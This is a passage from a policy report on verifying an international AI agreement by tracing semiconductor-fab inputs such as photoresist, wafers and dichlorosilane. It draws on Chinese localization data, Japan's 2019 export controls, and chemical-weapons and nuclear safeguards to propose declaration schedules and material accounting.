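The verifier should therefore expect resist orders to provide almost no evidence at the start of an agreement. In the earlier invented example, finding no suspicious purchases cut a 1 percent suspicion to about 0.1 percent. If a stockpile lowered the chance that a fab making undeclared chips would make suspicious purchases from 90 percent to 20 percent, finding none would cut the suspicion only to about 0.8 percent. After a year or two, the stockpiled resist would be too old to use, and the fab would have to buy more, mix its own or stop.

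To shorten this blind period, the verifier would need sellers' records from before the agreement, going back at least as far as each input's storage life. Two years of records would probably be enough for immersion resist. Records for resin would have to go back further, in case a state had stored resist ingredients, and those for wafers and durable spare parts would have to go back many years. Sellers could be required to preserve these records as soon as negotiations began, before anyone had a reason to destroy them.

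The verifier would also need an opening inventory, a count of the stock that the state declares when monitoring starts. Past purchases, minus what declared fabs have probably used, should roughly match that count. A lower count could mean that someone had moved stock to an undeclared site.

Like the national wafer count, this comparison would be too coarse for wafers, because a 1 percent error in one year's figures could hide more than seven years' supply for the reference fab. Immersion resist is easier to account for because it has fewer buyers, but SMIC's advanced lines, at their forecast 2026 capacity, would use six months' supply for the reference fab in only about ten days. SMIC could buy that much extra shortly before the count, send it elsewhere, and still have an ordinary safety stock on its books.

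Inspectors could make such a transfer harder to hide by recording the lot number of every resist bottle in SMIC's stores and comparing the list with the supplier's shipments. Bottles that had arrived in the past few weeks should mostly still be on the shelf, since SMIC would normally use older ones first. If recent lots were missing while older ones remained, inspectors could ask SMIC what had happened to those deliveries. They would have to record the lot numbers within weeks of the agreement taking effect, because SMIC would soon use up the older bottles and could then claim to have used the missing ones as well.

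## Allowing for domestic substitutes

A fab that runs on stockpiled resist has to buy more within a year or two. If a factory in its own country makes the resist, the fab can keep ordering for as long as it operates, and no foreign seller will have a record of the orders. Evidence from foreign suppliers therefore weakens as a state learns to make its own inputs. China is the main case because its government wants domestic suppliers for nearly everything a fab uses, and its market is large enough to support them. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026) cites SEMI's figure of $15.6 billion for China's semiconductor materials market, about a fifth of the world total and 12.5 percent more than a year earlier.

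The localization rate is the share of a country's demand for an input that its own producers meet. A low rate does not rule out a secret fab running on domestic inputs, because a government can decide who gets the domestic supply. If Chinese firms met only 1 percent of national demand for some chemical, the government could send their entire output to one secret fab.

A verifier who sees only foreign sales would learn much less from them if an undeclared fab could buy from domestic suppliers. In the earlier invented example, suppose domestic suppliers cut the chance that such a fab makes suspicious purchases abroad from 90 percent to 10 percent. Seeing suspicious purchases would then raise the estimated probability of an undeclared fab from 1 percent to about 5 percent, instead of 31 percent, and finding none would barely lower it.

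### Rates by input

The best-known rates are for resist and come from the China Electronics Materials Industry Association. Báo Mới dates them to 2025. The rates for tools come from the research firm MIR, and CNews takes them from a Nikkei report. The rate for dichlorosilane is Chinese output divided by Chinese demand, using figures from a trade case discussed below.

| Input | Share met by Chinese producers | Basis |
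|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | About half | Bernstein analyst's estimate, 2025 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Over 65% | Trade press, 2026 |
| Dichlorosilane | About 30% | Output divided by demand, first half of 2025 |
| g-line and i-line resist | 20–25% | Industry association, 2025 |
| KrF resist | About 3% | Industry association, 2025 |
| ArF resist | Under 1% | Industry association, 2025 |
| Masks for 28 nm and below | About 3% | Industry association; probably excludes masks that fabs make themselves |
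| Etching tools | 37%, up from 10% in 2021 | MIR, by spending, 2025 |
| Cleaning tools | 30%, up from 23% in 2021 | MIR, by spending, 2025 |
| All wafer-processing tools | 21%, up from 10% in 2021 | MIR, by spending, 2025 |

The table has no rates for polishing slurry or for wet chemicals such as acids and solvents, for which reliable public figures seem to be lacking.

Estimates of the Chinese-made share of tools run from 21 to 55 percent because they measure different things. MIR's figure is close to the 23 percent of annual spending that 이 reports. The same article puts the share of installed tools at 35 percent, up from 25 percent a year earlier, as does Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. That rise is hard to believe if the figure covers every machine in every fab. Even if China's stock of tools had grown by a fifth in 2025, about 85 percent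 of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the share that much. The 35 percent more likely describes the tools that fabs installed that year.

The highest figure comes from 莊's *中國晶片「去美化」重大進展！半導體設備國產化提前破50％、7奈米驗證提速*, which relays a South China Morning Post report on government documents. Chinese firms reportedly won 55 percent by value of the tool contracts for new and expanded 300 mm lines. Those contracts came to about 43 billion yuan, or roughly 6 billion dollars, while SEMI puts the whole Chinese tool market in 2025 at 49 billion dollars, so the 55 percent applies to perhaps an eighth of the spending. The same account gives a domestic rate of 18 percent for lithography, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese semiconductor association's description of that rate as extremely low.

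The share of domestic equipment in new lines still matters to a verifier, because a hidden fab would be a new line. According to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*, the Chinese government requires new production lines to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment and subsidises purchases of it by up to 15 percent. A secret fab that followed these rules would already be absent from many foreign suppliers' order records.

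### From laboratory to fab

ArF resist has the lowest rate in the table, and the reference fab depends on it most. Jiangsu Nata Opto-electronic Material developed one of the first Chinese versions. According to ECNS, the company's revenue from ArF resist passed 10 million yuan in 2024, and its supply was stable in 2025. Ten million yuan is about 0.2 percent of the Chinese market for all semiconductor resist in 2024, which 中财网 values at 5.6 billion yuan. By August 2026 six of Nata's ArF resists had passed customers' tests and were on sale, while others were still in testing, according to the company's statement in 第一财经's *南大光电：ArF光刻胶有六款产品通过客户验证并实现销售，目前50吨产能尚未满产* (2026). CNews reported that Nata told investors in October that it was still testing its high-end resists.

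These dates cover only the last part of the development process. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai describes an earlier stage at Shanghai Sinyang, which makes plating and cleaning chemicals and began work on resist in about 2016. A decade later, the company has sold some KrF resist for mature processes, and it received 11 million yuan in government subsidies for resist development in 2025 alone.

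Customer testing usually takes two to three years, so a resist that entered testing in October 2026 would reach volume production in late 2028 or 2029. Sinolink's Li Yang says Chinese firms are also analysing finished foreign resists to work out their formulas, which may shorten the laboratory stage but does not replace fab trials.

A verifier cannot rule out that a state willing to accept a low yield could already run the reference fab on Chinese resist. Nata says it has capacity for 50 tonnes of ArF resist, presumably a year, and is not using all of it. The reference fab would need 1.4 to 4.1 tonnes of immersion resist a year, so Nata's plant could supply between 12 and 36 such fabs while China's localization rate stayed below 1 percent. The obstacle is quality. Nata's statements give the number of approved products but not the layers or chip generations they serve, and some may be dry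 grades. Six approved products might also be too few for a process with 35 immersion layers, although one resist can often serve several of them.

### Ingredients, bottles and purification

A domestic resist may still depend on foreign ingredients, since Chinese resist firms import most of theirs. Founder Securities, cited by CNews, explains that resist developed slowly in China at first, so ingredient makers had little reason to invest. Analysts cited by 中财网 say a resist maker that produces its own resin can avoid foreign controls and pass customer tests sooner.

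A verifier could use resin imports to set an upper limit on domestic resist production, much as a wafer count limits the number of chips. At the assumed 5 percent solids, a tonne of resin makes at most about 20 tonnes of resist. If Nata ran its plant at full capacity with foreign resin, it would need about 2.5 tonnes a year, and its suppliers would know. But the reference fab's share would be only 70 to 200 kilograms. Photoacid generator is a small part of the solids. If that part is 5 percent, the fab would account for 3 to 10 kilograms a year, an amount a resist maker could lose in failed batches. The ingredient records would also lead only to the resist maker, and the verifier would still have to ask it where the resist went.

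Resist makers also need filters and purification columns to remove particles and traces of metal. Some of this equipment may come from abroad, but makers rarely buy columns, and other branches of chemistry use similar ones. Resist also needs glass bottles that don't release metal ions into it and that block the wavelengths that would expose it. Until recently China imported almost all of these bottles, mostly from Japanese firms that sold them together with resist. CNews reports that Li Lecheng, China's industry minister, has announced a domestic bottle, which is now on trial in production. Empty resist bottles would have been a good lead to a hidden resist plant when only foreign firms made them.

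Some domestic substitutes do not depend on foreign suppliers further up the supply chain. Producers make dichlorosilane by rearranging trichlorosilane, or recover it as a by-product of polysilicon production. China dominates polysilicon production, so it can make this gas from start to finish.

### The dichlorosilane duties

A government can also speed up substitution by making imports more expensive. On 8 September 2026, China began to require cash deposits on dichlorosilane from Japan, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The rate is 80.8 percent for Denal Silane and 99.2 percent for Shin-Etsu and all other Japanese companies. China's commerce ministry had provisionally found that Japanese firms were dumping the gas, or selling it too cheaply, and that this had harmed Chinese producers, but it has yet to make a final ruling. The deposits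 are one of several Chinese measures against Japan during the dispute over Taiwan, so the alleged dumping may be only part of the reason for them.

The ministry's ruling, which CNews published in full, contains something rare for a chip input: national supply and demand in kilograms.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand, tonnes | 333 | 340 | 446 | 245 |
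| Imports from Japan, tonnes | 265 | 237 | 293 | 146 |
| Japan's share of the market | 80% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Chinese output, tonnes | 19 | 98 | 140 | 74 |
| Output as a share of demand | 6% | 29% | 31% | 30% |

The import figures came from the Chinese company that brought the complaint, which got them from an industry body. They may be imprecise, but the trend is clear. Chinese output grew more than sevenfold in two years. Japanese firms shipped more in 2024 than in 2022 but lost market share, because Chinese producers took most of the growth.

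The duties could take this much further. Tangshan Sanfu, the company behind the complaint, makes most of China's output. The ministry published only ranges and index numbers, which together imply that the company's plant ran at about 15 to 25 percent of capacity in 2024. The idle capacity could have made at least 250 tonnes a year, equal to most of what China imported from Japan.

Whether that gas is good enough for advanced chips is disputed. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide Japan, which sells Denal's gas, told the ministry that their gas was better and went into advanced chips. The ministry rejected the claim because the companies had submitted no supporting documents, and noted that several chipmakers buy from both countries. ABC News describes Japan as the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. The ruling's definition of the product does not settle the dispute, because it requires only 99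 percent purity, far below what any fab would accept.

Price would not affect a hidden fab either way. At the 2025 price of 220 yuan a kilogram, the reference fab's 180 kilograms a year would cost about 40,000 yuan, or less than 6,000 dollars, so even a doubling would not matter to it. The duties matter to a verifier because they will lead declared fabs to switch to Chinese gas, and the hidden fab's order will then be one of many placed with the same producer.

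### When Japan restricted South Korea

Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports to South Korea come close to a natural experiment in substitution because they suddenly limited one buyer's supply. They covered photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean silicon oxide; and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic film that display makers use. Global Trade Alert's *Japan* dates the restrictions from 4 July 2019 to 15 March 2023. Exporters had to apply for a licence for each transaction, where one permit had previously covered many, but Japan did not ban the exports.

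The three materials fared very differently. The delays in the table come from a commentary by Haggard and Kim for the Korea Economic Institute of America. The import shares come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), which compares trade in the restricted goods with trade in other goods.

| | Japan's share of Korean imports by value, 2018 | Delay | Estimated effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
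|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Liquid form held up until mid-November 2019 | Down 96.8% |
| Photoresist | 88% | First permits in August; easier bulk licences from December | No large fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | Permits resumed in September | No large fall |

Trade records can quickly become misleading, as they did for hydrogen fluoride in 2019. Japan exported 479 tonnes to South Korea in July, 83.7 percent less than in June (The Japan Times, 2019). Haggard and Kim found no significant change in the Korean chip sector's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019, but a verifier who estimated Korean chip production from the July export figure would have concluded that production had collapsed. Stocks probably covered the first weeks, and then chipmakers turned to other sources.

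Some of the replacement supply was foreign. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea shifted its purchases of the restricted chemicals towards Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Some of the resist may have come from the same suppliers in other countries, since JSR also ships resist from Belgium. Japanese export data would not have included shipments from Belgium.

The rest was domestic. The Korean company Soulbrain developed hydrogen fluoride of "twelve nines" purity, or about one part impurity per trillion, and in 2020 the trade minister announced that South Korea no longer depended on Japan for it. He had political reasons to say so, but the estimated 96.8 percent fall in Japanese exports is consistent with the claim. Resist was harder to replace because it is a secret mixture that the supplier tunes for each customer, whereas hydrogen fluoride is a simple molecule that a new supplier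 mainly has to purify. Japan had resumed resist deliveries within weeks, and the main new source was to be a 28-million-dollar plant that the American company DuPont announced in January 2020.

The finding that resist exports held up is weaker than it looks, because Makioka and Zhang had to use a customs category that covers all resist and other photographic chemicals. If the controls mainly affected EUV resist, the kind on the international control lists, a fall in that small trade could be too small to notice in the total.

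South Korea's government committed large sums to substitution. In August 2019 parliament approved 125 billion won, roughly 100 million dollars, for developing, testing and trial production of substitutes. The annual budget for materials and components then rose from 827 billion won to 2.1 trillion, and the government offered 2.5 trillion won in loans for investing in foreign firms with the necessary technology. These sums covered many products besides the three restricted ones. The machines in the reference fab would cost about 1.1 billion dollars, so a state that could afford the fab could also afford a programme to replace one or two of the chemicals the fab uses.

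South Korea had advantages that a secret programme would lack. Soulbrain could openly test its product in customers' fabs, and foreign suppliers were glad to sell. But China has the same advantages as long as its declared fabs do the testing, and a hidden fab can then use any domestic product they approve.

### Counting at the producers

When supply becomes domestic, the verifier has to measure what each domestic plant takes in, makes, holds in stock and ships, and to whom. There may be few such plants, at least at first. One company makes most of China's dichlorosilane, and only a handful make ArF resist.

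Dichlorosilane is an example of what inspectors would find. The ministry's ranges imply that Tangshan Sanfu sold between 37 and 80 percent of its 2024 output to Chinese customers. The rest may have been exported, used in other products or added to the company's unsold stock, which the ministry reported had piled up. That remainder was at least about 17 tonnes, enough to supply the reference fab for more than 90 years. Inspectors would have to weigh the stock, since the sales ledger alone would not show whether any of it had left.

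Ministry officials visited the plant on 15 and 16 April 2026 to check that the company's data were complete and accurate. So such an audit is practical, and a chemical producer will let auditors check its records when it wants something in return. But those auditors worked for the government that a verifier would be investigating, and they were trying to establish harm to the industry. An international inspector would need the right to bring scales, take samples and see the exact figures behind the published ranges.

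Foreign sellers' records do not remove the need for this even where imports continue. All the dichlorosilane that Air Liquide Japan exported to China went to an affiliate there, which repackaged and resold it. The ministry could not establish the resale prices because the affiliate submitted no documents. Japanese exporters also said they did not know exactly what their customers made with the gas. Tool companies may move in the same direction. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) quotes an unnamed representative of a German firm that is developing an "only-for-China" system. If the firm also builds and sells the system in China, its customer list may be there too.

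A state could evade the count by building a secret chemical plant to supply its secret fab. For most inputs this would be more trouble than diverting a little from a declared producer. Resist is the most likely exception, because the 4 tonnes needed a year could come from a pilot line small enough to fit inside an ordinary chemical plant. To find such a line, the verifier would have to check the resin makers' sales for a customer that sells no resist.

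Inspectors should start counting at each domestic producer before its product is good enough for a hidden fab to use. For resist, the long testing period gives them enough warning to do this. If the agreement required Chinese producers to report when they began testing an immersion resist, inspectors could complete their baseline counts before the first commercial shipment.

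## Setting up declarations and licences for chip inputs

If Chinese resist makers had to report new immersion resists, there would need to be rules on what else they report, above what quantity, and to whom. Two existing regimes could serve as models. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare what their industries make, use and trade, and inspectors check a sample of the declarations. Nuclear exporters rely more on licences and warn one another about orders they have refused.

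### Three schedules of chemicals

The convention bans chemical weapons, but many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. It therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, based roughly on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that a chemist can easily turn into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses in bulk to make plastics.

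The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The counts come from OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections.

| Chemicals | A site declares above, a year | Inspectors may visit above, a year | Declarable sites, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
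|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Small laboratory amounts | All declared sites | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 137 |

A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the limit in any of the past three years or expects to in the next year. The declaration gives the site's address, the building, the plant's capacity, the amounts made, used and traded, and the purpose. If the site sold the chemical, it must also state whether the buyer was another manufacturer or a trader. Reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for the next year are due 60 days before it starts. A site that adds production later must report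 the addition at least five days ahead.

Schedule 3 rules are looser than Schedule 2 rules. Only producers declare, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows that they report output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Inspectors give five days' notice, compared with 48 hours at a Schedule 2 site, and may stay for 24 hours rather than four days. They see records only if the state agrees, whereas at a Schedule 2 site they have a right to appropriate records.

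The last row covers plants that could make weapons ingredients even if they make nothing on the schedules. They make up most of the sites, but at the 2024 rate inspectors would visit each one about once every 32 years. Declarations are often imperfect even where nobody suspects cheating. OPCW's inspectors asked for further information in declarations after 108 of their 200 visits in 2024, and three visits were to plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection.

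### When importer and exporter disagree

Each state also declares how much of each chemical it sent to, or received from, every other state, and the OPCW compares the two sides' figures. It records a discrepancy when they differ by more than the declaration threshold. In the declarations for 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the thresholds. Of these, 567 (70 percent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports a similar share for 2019, 581 of 817.

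OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly innocent causes for discrepancies between two countries' declarations. An official may write "1,500 tonnes" instead of 1.5, or report the weight of a whole mixture when the listed chemical is only part of it. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years. Goods may also pass through a free port without the government's knowledge. Some governments apply the declaration threshold to each company instead of the national total. In OPCW's example, one country declares exports of 1.2 tonnes because its smaller traders fall below the threshold, while its partner declares imports of 2.6 tonnes.

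A discrepancy that occurs in 70 percent of ordinary trade is almost useless as a sign of secret diversion. Even if every diversion produced one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4, so finding one would raise a 1 percent probability of diversion only to 1.4 percent.

Schedule 1 trade is reported much more consistently. Both governments must notify the OPCW before each shipment, and in 2023 both did so and declared the transfer in 28 of 29 cases. These transfers are few and small, which makes them easier to report correctly, but advance notice from both governments would also suit chip inputs. Scanners have serial numbers and resist bottles have lot numbers, so a verifier could match individual items instead of comparing annual totals.

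### Nuclear suppliers: licences and shared refusals

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They set guidelines by consensus, but each government issues its own licences and no treaty binds them to follow the guidelines.

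The group keeps two lists. The trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as centrifuge rotors. Exporting these items triggers a requirement for international inspection in the buyer's country. The group adopted the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme. This list covers goods such as machine tools and strong alloys, and often defines them by performance. Aluminium tubes, for example, need a licence only above a set strength and diameter.

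When one member refuses a dual-use sale, it tells the others, and they should not approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the member that refused. A buyer therefore cannot simply take a refused order to another country. The refusals also create a record of who has been trying to buy what.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, receives some of this information through the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that it introduced in 1997. States that accept the protocol report exports of listed equipment every quarter, including the quantity, the recipient and the intended place of use. The IAEA can also ask an importing state to confirm a delivery. The reporting list is modelled on the trigger list and omits dual-use goods, so the IAEA does not routinely learn of dual-use purchases, which are the hardest to interpret.

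The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by creating a single lawful route for purchases. A government that wanted to let a firm sell Iran anything on either list had to submit a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's participants reviewed the proposal, normally within about a month, and the group's recommendation took effect unless the Council voted it down within five working days. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it would use trigger-list items, and let the exporting state check the use of dual-use goods.

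This procurement channel made violations easier to recognise because any purchase of listed goods outside it broke the rules, so nobody had to prove what the goods were for. But it handled only a few dozen proposals in its first three years, far fewer than a chip industry would generate. It closed in autumn 2025, when UN sanctions returned and the resolution behind it reached its expiry date, though governments still dispute which of the two ended it.

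### What the Khan network evaded

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought the parts separately. Swiss firms could sell it vacuum valves because export controls then covered complete centrifuges but not their ordinary components. A British company supplied inverters, which control motor speed, for what the buyer reportedly described as a textile mill.

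Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm made thousands of parts for Libya's order and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export controls. The parts went through a trading company in Dubai, and in October 2003 officials found them aboard a ship bound for Libya, in containers labelled as used machine parts. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

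The network avoided the lists by buying components, the licences by manufacturing in a country that did not require them, and the paperwork checks by using traders and lying about what the goods were for. A hidden fab could do the same by importing resin instead of resist, buying from a new plant in a third country and ordering through a declared fab. Export reporting could not have caught the Malaysian shipments either, because a government can report only the exports it knows about.

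American and British intelligence led to the seizure. Baker found the same pattern in the four countries where the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, the investigation began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 war. Almost all the evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so we can learn little from it about how well the newer reporting works.

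After Khan's exposure, the IAEA set up a small unit to analyse covert trade and asked governments to pass on suspicious enquiries that companies had received. An enquiry can reveal a buyer's plans even if the seller refuses the order, so a scheme for chip inputs should collect records of refused orders as well as sales.

### Tools have lists, materials mostly do not

Existing chip export controls resemble the nuclear lists mainly in their coverage of machines. The Congressional Research Service lists "materials and intermediates" among the parts of the supply chain that American controls leave open to China. The American rules of October 2023 confirmed that certain items, including photomasks, needed no licence under the new controls. The December 2024 rules added controls on more tools, including some that suit both old and advanced processes. The Wassenaar list covers EUV resist and EUV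 mask blanks, but the reference fab needs neither.

China, in turn, has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which foreign manufacturers need. Either government could therefore require licences for materials.

American export controls are also a poor source of records, because they are meant to keep goods from particular buyers. An exporter who sells an unlisted material to an unlisted company normally files no licence application. A verifier would learn more if a sale went ahead and the exporter reported full details of the customer than if a ban sent the customer to a domestic supplier.

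### A draft schedule

The draft below takes its three schedules from the chemical treaty and its advance licence from the nuclear regime. Schedule A contains inputs that no declared Chinese fab yet needs for commercial production. Schedule B contains inputs that are strong evidence of advanced chipmaking but have several lawful buyers. Schedule C contains inputs that have many lawful buyers but are still worth counting.

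Most thresholds are a tenth of the reference fab's lowest estimated yearly need, rounded down. That is about what the tenth-size fab would buy in a year, and even that fab's output would matter under the MIRI draft. The thresholds depend on all the assumptions behind the reference fab and would need checking against real fabs.

| Schedule | Input | Reference fab's need a year | A site declares above, a year |
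|---|---|---|---|
| A | EUV scanners, resist, mask blanks and pellicles | None; the EUV version needs 470–1,400 litres of EUV resist | Any amount |
| B | Immersion scanners, mask writers, advanced inspection tools | About 4 scanners and 20 inspection tools, bought once | One machine |
| B | ArF laser chambers | 3 | One |
| B | Immersion ArF resist | 1,400–4,100 litres | 100 litres |
| B | Resin for immersion resist | 70–200 kg, through its resist maker | 5 kg |
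| B | ArF-grade mask blanks | About 150 | 25 |
| C | 300 mm wafers | 46,800 | 4,500 |
| C | KrF resist | 1,000–3,500 litres | 75 litres |
| C | Etching and deposition tools for 300 mm wafers | 72, bought once | One machine |
| C | Focus rings | 1,100–2,000 | 100 |
| C | Neon-based laser gas | 280–540 m³ without recycling | 25 m³ |
| C | High-purity WF₆ | 240–2,400 kg | 20 kg |

The threshold for mask blanks can be higher than a tenth of the reference fab's need, because the tenth-size fab would still need about 100 blanks to make its first set of masks when copying an existing design. For laser gas, a threshold of 25 cubic metres would miss a tenth-size fab that recycled 90 percent of its neon, but lowering it to 2 cubic metres would cover many laboratories and clinics.

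Sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, solvents, nitrogen, hydrogen, helium, silane, NF₃ and resists for the oldest scanners are too common to put on the declaration list. Dichlorosilane is less common, but the reference fab's 180 kilograms a year would be only 0.04 percent of Chinese demand in 2024. Requiring declarations for these inputs would bring in thousands of honest buyers, with almost no chance of noticing the hidden one. Wafers are just as common, but they stay on the list because counting them puts an upper limit on all secret production.

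Chemical inspectors generally may visit a site only when it handles about ten times the declaration threshold. The same gap for chip inputs would be a mistake, because it would exempt fabs smaller than the reference fab from inspection. A single threshold for declarations and inspections would be simpler. It would cover some research lines, since a laboratory that ran one box of 25 wafers a week through 35 immersion layers would use 45 to 136 litres of resist a year, but there are few enough of these lines to visit.

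The thresholds should decide only which sites file a declaration. If they also decided which sales were reported, a tenth-size fab could split its 140 litres of immersion resist between two front companies and keep the purchases out of the records. Resist makers and toolmakers would therefore report every sale of a Schedule A or B input, with the lot or serial number, the delivery address and any trader in between. The buyer would separately confirm receipt. Producers of Schedule C inputs would report quarterly totals for each customer.

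The type of permission would also depend on the schedule. Each Schedule A sale would need its own licence, with the verifier's approval, as in the Iranian channel, which is manageable because there would be few requests. For Schedule B, a declared fab could hold a standing licence for its usual amounts, and only a new address, a new product or an unusual increase would need a separate decision. Schedule C goods would need no licence. SEMI puts China's tool market at 49 billion dollars, which implies fewer than 10,000 machines a year if machines average 5 million dollars each. That is too many for case-by-case review but few enough to register.

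Someone must also check that goods arrive and stay where the buyer said they would. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose adapting the American Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. These visits depend on the host government's cooperation, and American officials already struggle to get timely access to Chinese buyers of controlled technology. An agreement would have to give inspectors the right to that access within a set time.

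### Trade secrets and cost

Suppliers would reasonably object that such reports expose their customers' secrets. If a fab starts 3,250 wafers and buys enough resist for 260,000 coatings each month, anyone with both figures can work out that it prints about 80 layers per wafer. A competitor would find that number useful, and the split between resist grades even more useful.

The chemical regime limits such exposure in several ways. A UK government form lets British firms mark the confidentiality of the data they declare, and the OPCW tells states not to name the other country when they explain a discrepancy by email. But confidentiality is harder to protect when a market has only a few firms. A national total for immersion resist in China, for example, would largely reflect SMIC and the main memory makers. A verifier could hold detailed figures without publishing totals. This seems workable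 for an international inspectorate, but much less so for the American government, because American toolmakers and chip designers compete with Chinese ones.

The administrative burden looks modest. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* reports that officials deal with about 350 organisations a year to collect the information the law requires. Immersion resist and wafers have few suppliers. Fabs and parts makers would add more organisations, but they already keep detailed records of what they buy and sell.

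Licensing delays could cost far more than the paperwork. Slow licences would push honest Chinese fabs towards domestic inputs, which foreign records do not cover, much as Japan's 2019 controls pushed South Korean chipmakers towards other suppliers. This is the best reason to license only a few inputs and require registration for many others. Inspections could also be expensive if they stopped production. Baker's cost estimate assumes that monitors can check a fab's output without interrupting it, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Checking a storeroom and its delivery notes would rarely require a fab to stop production.

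### A producer state under suspicion

The Japanese and Dutch governments would have little reason to hide a Chinese fab in their declarations. But Chinese producers now make about half of China's 300 mm wafers, and their declarations would pass through the Chinese government, which might own the fab. It could leave out a plant or report too little output.

Syria's first declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 2013, was incomplete. Under questioning, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria's declarations and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. OPCW (2026) describes more than 11 years of work on the gaps.

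A false declaration still has some value to a verifier, because the state has to keep it consistent with suppliers' records, inspectors' samples and its own later answers. Syria's amendments show that persistent questions can extract information. They also show how long a state can stall, since the OPCW got a chance to resolve the remaining questions only after the government fell in December 2024. An agreement on chips would need deadlines, because the reference fab could make enough chips for a banned training run in less than ten days. For instance, a state could have 30 days to explain a missing shipment, after which inspectors could visit the producer and the stated recipient without further consent. China would accept such a rule only if its own inspectors had the same rights at American, Japanese and Taiwanese plants, and Taiwan's participation would be awkward for the same reasons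 as with resist records.

### Supplier groups as cartels

Many developing countries see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a club of rich exporters that decides what others may buy. The group has strengthened this complaint by making exceptions to its own rules. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule requiring inspection of all nuclear activities, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A group for chip inputs would look even worse to Beijing, because the countries that would run it have spent years trying to slow Chinese chipmaking.

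The chemical convention handles this better by making membership an advantage, since only states that join may trade Schedule 2 chemicals with other members. The Iranian channel also gave the buyer a seat on the commission that oversaw the deal. An agreement on chips could promise declared fabs standing licences for Schedule B inputs by default, and require a written reason for any refusal, which the buyer could challenge. That would help Chinese chipmakers, who now face controls that can change at short notice. But the United States and its allies would have to give up some of their ability to withhold supplies, which they may value more than the records.

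Foreign suppliers can start keeping better records before such a bargain is reached. Baker suggests building a limited verification system first, because each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could already ask their firms to preserve sales records for Schedule A and B inputs, including lot numbers and delivery addresses. This would not require China's consent. If China later signed an agreement, the verifier would have part of the sales history needed to check China's opening inventory.

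## Balancing the accounts for wafers and chemicals

A verifier can use an opening inventory and suppliers' delivery records to trace an input to a declared fab. It must then find out whether the fab used everything it received or passed some on to an undeclared fab. Nuclear inspectors answer the same question about uranium and plutonium with bookkeeping that allows for measurement error.

### How nuclear accounting works

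The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes the method. Each plant, or part of a plant, forms a material balance area, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. After each stocktaking, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a declared fab's storeroom has 50,000 blank wafers at the start of a month. It receives 100,000, sends 99,000 to the production line and has 50,900 left at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 100 wafers. The fab may have broken them, miscounted them or sent them somewhere else.

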